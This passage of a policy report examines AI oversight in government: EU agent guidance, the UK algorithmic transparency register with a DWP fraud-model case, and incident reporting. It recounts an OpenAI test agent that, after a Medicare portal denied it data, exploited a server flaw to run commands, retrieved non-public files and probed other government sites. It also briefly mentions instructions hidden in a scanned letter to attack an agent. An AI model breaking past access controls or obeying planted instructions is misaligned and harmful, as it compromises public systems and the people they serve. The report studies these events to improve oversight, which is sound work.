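Official guidance so far recognises agents more than it explains how to supervise them. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that outside assessment bodies can apply to examine. Of the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently have their own codes in the Omnibus list, and a provider can assess its own benefits agent. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems and on transparency. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, the *Human Oversight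 Guideline*.

The Act already required the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 25, and the European Union has now extended that requirement to the deployer's duties in Article 26. For agents, the guidelines would be most useful if they specified which intermediate steps a person must be able to see and stop, and whether a new tool or permission counts as a significant change. If the guidelines leave the status of new tools and permissions unclear, the benefits agency could give an older agent access to the payment system in 2028 and still claim that it had until August 2030 to comply.

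## United Kingdom: public records of government algorithms

A public register can show anyone that a system exists, while the EU's right to an explanation helps a claimant after a decision against her. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), first published in November 2021, is a template that public bodies fill in to describe each algorithmic tool. The government publishes the records on its main website, GOV.UK. Use of the template has been mandatory across central government since February 2024.

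### Who must publish, and for which tools

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to all departments, and to arm's-length bodies (public agencies with some independence from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. Councils and police forces do not have to publish records, but some do, including Camden Council and West Midlands Police.

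From the pilot stage onward, a tool needs a record if it significantly influences a decision-making process that affects the public, or if it interacts directly with the public. A tool can meet the first test just by assisting an official. The renewal agent would meet both tests, since it proposes outcomes and writes to claimants. A language model that only summarised claimants' letters for an officer would probably need a record too, because the policy lists a very similar tool as an example.

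Most internal tools fall outside the policy. It gives the example of an algorithm that decides whether two database entries describe the same person. A mistake by such an algorithm could matter a great deal to a benefits claimant. If it merged her file with that of someone with a similar name, the next request for medical evidence might go to the wrong address. The policy says that context matters, so a careful benefits agency would publish a record of the tool, but an official who skimmed the examples might reasonably think this unnecessary.

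### What a record contains and what it can leave out

Each record opens with a short summary for general readers. The longer second part is for journalists, campaigners and other specialists. It gives the job title of the official responsible for the tool, explains how staff use and review its output, and covers training, appeals, data, performance, impact assessments and risks. It also names any supplier and describes the purchase and the supplier's access to data. The UK government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), asks public bodies with several suppliers to explain which company is responsible for which part of the tool. A record for the renewal agent should therefore name both the integrator and the model maker.

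Officials can leave out of a record only what they could lawfully refuse to release if someone requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. Under UK government policy, a vaguer answer is preferable to an empty field when the detail is sensitive. A public body should withhold a whole record only if it could not confirm that the tool exists.

Suppliers may object that the record would reveal commercial secrets. The policy warns departments not to apply the exemption for such secrets too broadly and tells them to make clear, when they invite bids, how much transparency they expect. In *Public Sector*, a written answer to Parliament, Murray (2025) said suppliers must provide enough information for the records. A buyer should still put this duty in the contract.

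### The record of a benefit fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to estimate the probability that a request for a Universal Credit advance is fraudulent. Universal Credit is the main working-age benefit, and an advance helps people pay their bills before their first regular payment. DWP sends high-risk requests to an employee before paying.

DWP's record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, is quite informative. DWP built the model without a supplier. It mixes the requests rated high-risk with a randomly selected control group, and does not tell the employee the risk rating or that the model made the referral. This is a good defence against automation bias, because the employee cannot defer to a rating she does not see. The control group also lets DWP compare the model with random selection.

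On that comparison, the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud. The record does not give the underlying rate of fraud, which determines how many honest people the model flags. If two in every 100 randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, about six in every 100 flagged requests would be, and the other 94 would come from people who had done nothing wrong. If the underlying rate were 20 in 100, about 60 in every 100 flagged requests would be fraudulent.

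The description of human involvement is also confusing. DWP states that people make "all payment decisions", but elsewhere it compares payment times with requests that are "approved automatically". A person probably decides every referred request, while many others are approved without one. This would be sensible, since the automatic decisions favour the claimant, but DWP should explain it clearly. For flagged requests that an employee later approves, the median delay is one day longer than for automatic approvals, but the median does not show how long the longest delays are.

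DWP withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. They include the model's name, version and architecture, almost everything about its training data, and how often DWP uses it. DWP has a fair case for hiding the characteristics that raise a risk score, because a fraudster could avoid them. The case for keeping the frequency of use completely secret seems weaker. DWP disclosed in the same record that it paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, and *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of people profiled in a year at around one million. An exact referral rate might help a fraudster judge the chance of a check, but DWP could have published a broad range.

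In July 2025, five months before the record appeared, DWP published a fairness assessment, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). DWP found minimal concerns of discrimination but promised to retrain the model to reduce some statistical disparities. It also acknowledged that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, as Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports. Because the record gives no version number or retraining date, a reader cannot tell whether it describes the old model or a new one.

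The section on risks is even weaker, because DWP repeats its conclusion that concerns are minimal and names no particular risk. A claimant whose request DWP refused could learn that a model might have referred her and that she can appeal in the usual way, but not whether it did refer her, what made her look risky, or how often appeals succeed.

The record also came late, on 16 December 2025. Years earlier, the legal charity Public Law Project reported in *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* that it had found confirmation of the fraud model in the department's accounts, after DWP had refused many information requests. When an MP asked in March 2025 for a publication date, the minister, Western (2025), gave none in *Department for Work and Pensions*.

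### How complete is the register?

The register has grown quickly from a very small base. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, of which 53 were less than a year old. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament in July that there were over 70. The article *Designing transparency for government AI* gives 125 in spring 2026, and an undated count of GOV.UK's search index, *Document type*, gives 155. Ministers have not always given up-to-date figures. In November 2025 Murray told Parliament there were "over 36", about half the figure Clark had given four months before.

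These counts can't be converted into a compliance rate, because the number of tools that should have records is unknown. Ian Murray, a science and technology minister, told MPs in February 2026 that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use (Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*). Asked separately whether the department kept or planned a register of AI systems, he pointed to the ATRS records. Those records are a poor substitute for a full inventory, because the policy excludes most internal systems.

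The government says departments met their target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. The target left out arm's-length bodies and any tool that a department launched or discovered after March, so the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* overstates the result when it describes it as "a full picture" of central government's use of algorithms.

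Enforcement depends on spending controls because the duty is government policy, not law. According to Murray, a team that requests money for a tool in scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), issued a year earlier, was less strict. It says a team that answers "no" must explain why but is not automatically rejected. The rule may have become stricter since. Either version could miss an agent that a supplier adds to software the department already pays for, because nobody would need to request new money.

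*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026 by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware when AI affects them and their rights. The committee gave the government two months to respond. Earlier that month, Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* described the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable.

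Big Brother Watch says DWP has rolled out further benefit fraud models that look for undeclared savings, long stays abroad, incorrect housing costs and undisclosed partners. But DWP told Parliament in 2025 that the advances model was the only machine learning model "deployed at scale in live service", according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. Both statements could be true if the other models were still pilots. The ATRS covers pilots too, though, so that would not excuse DWP from publishing records for them.

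### Do the government's agents have records?

Visitors to the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* can filter by organisation, function, technical capability and stage of development, but not by autonomy, so there is no easy way to find agents. None of the 50 or so summaries on the first page of results describes its tool as an agent. A few of the tools act on other systems. One, for example, automatically creates cases for the data protection regulator, but it is unclear from its summary whether the tool plans its own steps or follows a fixed rule.

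The most prominent candidate for a public record is the GOV.UK assistant that the government chose Anthropic to develop. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* reports that the assistant will first help jobseekers with career advice and training. It needs a record if members of the public use it in a pilot.

One of the UK government summaries describes a tool that helps users look for a better job and explore training. This description fits the government's best-known assistant, but it fits DWP's Work Hub equally well. DWP's *Work Hub terms of use* name Amazon Web Services as a partner, but the summary names neither product nor supplier, so readers cannot tell from the list whether the assistant has a record. Adding a product name and an "acts on other systems" filter would take very little work.

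### Public lists in other countries

The OECD's *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2025) maps public repositories of algorithms around the world. The repositories' totals are hard to compare because governments count different things.

| List | Approximate size | Coverage | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK ATRS records | 155 | Tools that influence decisions or deal with the public | Long records, sometimes with many fields withheld |
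| US federal inventory | 3,611 for 2025 | Most civilian uses, including internal ones | Short entries with labels for high-impact and agentic uses |
| Canada's AI register | More than 400 at its launch in November 2025 | Federal AI systems, including internal ones | Short entries; impact assessments are separate |
| Dutch algorithm register | More than 1,000 | National and local bodies, including simple rule-based algorithms | Purpose, legal basis, human involvement and risks |

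The US inventory is much better than the UK's for learning how widely agencies use AI, and its agentic label at least gives readers a way to start a search. But as noted earlier, the 2025 form no longer includes a question about whether a system can act without direct human involvement. UK departments describe human review in prose, which is more informative when they write it carefully. The Dutch register covers many municipalities, where people often deal with government most directly. Oklahoma's registry of agents has more suitable fields than any of these lists, but it is internal.

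A legal duty to publish does not guarantee that the public gets useful information. Australian agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many agencies made theirs difficult to locate or included little meaningful information. A central register like the UK's solves the problem of locating them.

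### What an agent's record would need

The ATRS template has a field for a system's output. DWP could complete it in six words because its model produces a probability. The renewal agent produces letters, file entries and proposals, and its effect on a claimant depends on what other systems do with them. The agent's record would therefore need more fields, which are shown here with invented figures.

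| Extra field | Possible entry for the renewal agent |
| --- | --- |
| Tools and connected systems | Reads case files; drafts in the letter system; cannot open the payment system |
| Permitted actions | May request documents and propose outcomes; may not end awards |
| Autonomy level | An officer approves every letter, reduction and termination |
| Approvals | Officers refused 500 of 25,000 proposed reductions and terminations last year |
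| Reversals | The agency later reversed 750 of those that officers approved |
| Changes | New model in May; no new permissions |

A low refusal rate is ambiguous by itself, so readers also need to know how many decisions were reversed on appeal. The agency knows of up to 1,250 bad proposals, of which officers stopped 500, or 40%. The true share is probably lower, because some claimants never appeal. A journalist could reasonably ask the agency why its main safeguard missed most of the errors it knows about.

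Agencies would also have to update an agent's record more often than a model's, because a new permission can turn an agent that proposes outcomes into one that stops payments, even if its model is unchanged. The agency should publish the updated record before it grants the permission, so that claimants' advisers know about the change before anyone loses money.

### What suppliers disclose about their agents

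An agency can publish technical facts about an agent only if it knows them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information. For 25, they found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found nothing about third-party testing. Only four had a system card written specifically for the agent. Many developers publish a system card for the underlying model, but it cannot describe tools and permissions added later.

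These figures concern public disclosure, and a supplier may give a government customer much more in confidence, particularly if the contract requires a system card. The Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A public body that accepts liability for an agent has a strong reason to insist on seeing the agent's test results, and should negotiate the right to publish at least a summary.

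The benefits agency can fill in most of the extra fields without relying on the supplier to disclose information, because the agency decides what the agent may do, its officers approve or refuse the proposals, and its staff correct wrongful terminations. Trade secrecy would therefore be a weak reason for withholding those figures. If the supplier's software does not count approvals and refusals, the agency should ask for that function when it buys the agent.

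### Do public records prevent or correct mistakes?

A department that must describe its safeguards in public may notice that it has none. The UK government's guidance similarly says that writing a record helps teams think through risks and accountability. Most teams take three to five hours to write one once they have the information, so all 155 records would have taken at most about 775 hours, less than half of one official's working year. Collecting the facts and getting approval take longer, but a department needs those facts anyway to run the tool responsibly.

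Robodebt suggests that publicity alone does little to restrain a government, because the Australian government kept averaging incomes long after outsiders had noticed the error. A published record of the method could have helped claimants' lawyers earlier, but it would not have obliged the department to answer them. Registers would be more effective if a named official had to reply to a documented complaint about a tool within a fixed time.

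Few claimants will read the records. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* reports that members of the public did not necessarily look for such information but wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise it for them. This division of labour is reasonable and already happening. The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, relied partly on assurances from other organisations when it inquired about the advances model, and DWP pointed it to the ATRS record (IMA, 2026). However, DWP wrote that record about its own model and withheld nearly all the information about data, so the record provides limited independent reassurance. Specialists need access to the withheld fields, in confidence if necessary.

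In March 2026, the Government Digital Service evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. Trust is a doubtful measure of success, because an accurate record of a bad tool should reduce it. A more useful measure would be how many errors outsiders found through the register and how many changes departments made as a result.

Attackers can also read the records. They might use the name of the renewal agent's model to refine instructions hidden in a scanned medical letter. The UK government accepts that some technical details should stay private but calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence". If knowing an agent's general design is enough to break it, secrecy will not fix the problem. The agency can publish that the agent cannot stop payments, because a working limit still holds when an attacker knows about it. It should withhold the patterns it uses to detect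 forgeries, and could give the date of each model change without naming the version.

If the register is incomplete, people may wrongly take a missing record as evidence that no tool exists. The government could reduce that risk by publishing, for each department, the date of its last search for tools, the number found in scope and the number still without a record. It could give an independent auditor a list of the tools whose existence it cannot disclose.

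## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal: telling a government about an incident

A public register lists the AI that a government uses, so the government cannot use it to learn about an agent that somebody else runs. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not find out until OpenAI emailed it in September.

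### Eighty-three days from access to notice

OpenAI was training an experimental model to answer research questions from published statistics. One task was about government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reports the company's statement. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. After the portal denied it the data, the model found a flaw that let it run commands on the server.

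In November the government gave Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct most of this timeline.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
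| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours later | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | 97 |

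It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent entered the portal, so some accounts use that date and count 84 days.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training runs and found the Medicare incident. It reported the incident by email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff check once a day. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and heard nothing about it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that Altman had not known, although others in the company had (LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*).

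Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that it was better "to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

### What the agent reached and what is disputed

In its email, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, such as passwords and access keys. But the late-September statement relayed by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved.

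An agency needs to replace stolen credentials immediately. Unless OpenAI corrected the email privately, Services Australia had the wrong information for more than two weeks about whether it needed to replace any credentials.

OpenAI has consistently said the agent did not reach anyone's medical records. This is mostly the company's own finding, but Marles supported it by saying the portal held combined statistics, not patient records.

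Officials and OpenAI also gave different accounts of the agent's use of three other government websites. Officials first described it as authorised access to public information, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. OpenAI later said that its agents had obtained operational logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI was unsure whether some of the reporting data they retrieved from Victoria's health department should have been accessible.

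Nobody has established whether the agent's actions broke Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says they did not, but it also reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation is therefore only weak evidence that the access was legal.

### Why a contract could not have required notice

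No public account mentions a government contract that covered the agent, and one is very unlikely because OpenAI described an internal training run. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged at the October hearing that companies could currently decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities.

Even if Services Australia had bought ChatGPT for its staff, an ordinary incident clause would not have required OpenAI to tell it about the incident. The 72-hour notice in the GSA clause, for example, covers only the model used for the contract, and the agent in the portal ran on a different model and was doing OpenAI's own work.

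A government could also ask suppliers to promise to report any unauthorised access by any of their models to any public body's systems. This is worth requesting because a company that wants government business may agree to it. But the promise would bind only the companies that sign, so the benefits agency in the earlier example could negotiate excellent terms for its renewal agent and still not be told when an agent from a company that hasn't signed reads its claimants' files.

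Only legislation can impose a duty to report incidents on someone who runs an AI agent but has sold nothing to the government. The duty would have to apply to anyone who runs an agent, including during training and internal testing, and treat unauthorised access to someone else's system as reportable even if nobody is hurt.

### Existing duties to report

The table compares three laws with the contract term. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most capable models.

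| Duty | Who must tell whom | What starts the clock | How long it runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system tells the national regulator where the incident happened | Becoming aware of a serious incident | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's frontier-AI law | Developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
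| Australia's Privacy Act | Organisation that holds personal information tells the Information Commissioner and the people affected | Reasonable grounds to believe that a breach is likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable; up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |
| GSA clause | Contractor tells the US government | Discovering an incident that may affect government data | 72 hours, then daily updates |

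None of these duties would clearly have required OpenAI to notify Australia. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and it is uncertain whether any system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. The AI Act separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. But the Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, and retrieving combined health statistics probably does not qualify.

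California's definition is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count too, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The Australian duty falls on the organisation whose data someone has accessed. If the agent had taken patient records, Services Australia might have had to tell the patients. But that law would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, which could not have assessed the breach without knowing about it.

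### A clock that starts at discovery

About two-thirds of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August, an immediate notice would have come 54 days after the access. A 72-hour limit would have required notice by 15 August, 57 days after the access, and a 15-day limit by 27 August, 69 days after it.

Faster detection makes a much larger difference. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they misuse the internet. Kwon said this had let the company tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is one case, described by the company, but it suggests that notice within days is feasible.

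As with the GSA clause, a reporting deadline that runs from discovery can favour a company that seldom checks its records. Lawmakers could run the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident, but the two sides might then argue for years about when that was. A direct duty to monitor agents while they have internet access would be easier to enforce. Each notice should also give the dates of both the access and its discovery, so that a regulator can see which companies are slow to detect incidents.

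OpenAI says it spends more than US$500,000 a day using AI to review about 50 petabytes of old data for similar incidents. This cost may persuade developers to monitor agents live, but it may also lead smaller companies to check little of their old data unless the law requires it.

Services Australia also failed to detect the intrusion. Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, and Albanese said the government would investigate why its own systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Government agencies need their own ways to detect intrusions in any case, because criminals won't report their attacks even if the law requires it.

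### What a useful notice contains

A notice should list what the agent did, with exact times, so that the agency can find the events in its own records. OpenAI's email described the main actions but called the matter a "security vulnerability", which a busy employee could take to mean a flaw that no one had exploited yet. A notice's opening line should say that an agent has already entered the system.

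The notice should also say what data the agent reached, and separate what the company has confirmed from what it is still checking. OpenAI could have written that it had found no evidence so far that credentials were stolen, that its review was continuing, and that the agency should replace the credentials as a precaution. A company that sends its first notice within hours will get some facts wrong, so it should give a time for the next update. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report and complete it later.

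The company must preserve the agent's logs and say how investigators can get them. OpenAI helpfully offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", but after 83 days an agency may have deleted some of its own records, leaving the developer's logs as the only full account. The company should promise in the notice to keep the logs for a stated period and to hand over a copy.

Finally, it should name the other bodies affected. OpenAI's review had identified activity on all four Australian websites by mid-August. A single notice covering all four, sent to a national security centre staffed around the clock, would have let federal and state officials compare records immediately. It could also have shortened the nine days the news took to get from the public inbox to the Prime Minister's office.

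### Should governments share the notices?

One developer's agents can affect many organisations in several countries, and each organisation may know only about its own incident. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. If governments pooled these notices, they could see whether one company's agents kept attacking the same kind of system, or whether a fix had failed.

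Sharing is also risky, because a notice may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and now take about 10 hours. Other agencies with the same software therefore need the warning within hours, but attackers could use a leaked notice just as quickly. A sensible compromise is to circulate the developer's name, the dates and the type of system immediately, and share details of the flaw only with those who must repair it.

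Companies may worry that a regulator will use their notice to punish them. Under a limited-use rule, a regulator cannot base a penalty on information a company had to report, but it can still investigate and penalise the company using other evidence. This seems a fair exchange, provided the protection doesn't cover late or misleading notices.

Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. The tabled messages show that Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Some delay is reasonable while staff repair a system, but a government might also delay to avoid embarrassment. The law should therefore set a deadline for the government to publish a summary.

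Sharing between countries is the least developed part of incident reporting. California's law lets the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies receive a developer's report, but does not mention foreign governments. Australia might therefore not learn of an incident even when the developer reports it correctly at home. British prime minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in November 2027 on safeguards that include incident reporting by developers, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The UK would also need to change its own rules, because *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in them.

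### What Australia's inquiry recommends

The Australian Parliament set up its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI's email (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). The breach gave the committee a much more concrete problem to consider. On 12 October it advised Albanese to make frontier developers track incidents, report them promptly and meet clear deadlines.

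The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. They include active monitoring of risks, reporting deadlines, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Such evaluators could speed up detection, because they might notice an intrusion that the company had missed or preferred not to investigate. The committee also wants to extend limited-use protection to reports of possible unauthorised activity.

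The government had already accepted the 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies, and announced on 10 November that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a duty to notify the government "rapidly" and a proposed regulator that could impose significant penalties. Nobody has yet said how many hours or days "rapidly" means. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). It has not released the review's full report, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* attributes this to national security concerns.

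The proposed duties would apply only to frontier AI companies that operate in Australia. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", which suggests a smaller developer's agent could do the same thing. A duty based on what an agent does would cover that developer too, although Australia would struggle to enforce it against a company with no business there.

The agencies' review also suggested a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. This would address slow detection more directly than a deadline, since live monitoring is clearly one such step. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes a similar complaint. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

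A new offence would also give companies a stronger reason to stay quiet. Australia's lawmakers will need to decide whether limited-use protection applies to criminal prosecutions as well as to a regulator's penalties. If it doesn't cover prosecutions, a company's lawyers may advise saying as little as possible in the first notice, when the agency most needs the details.
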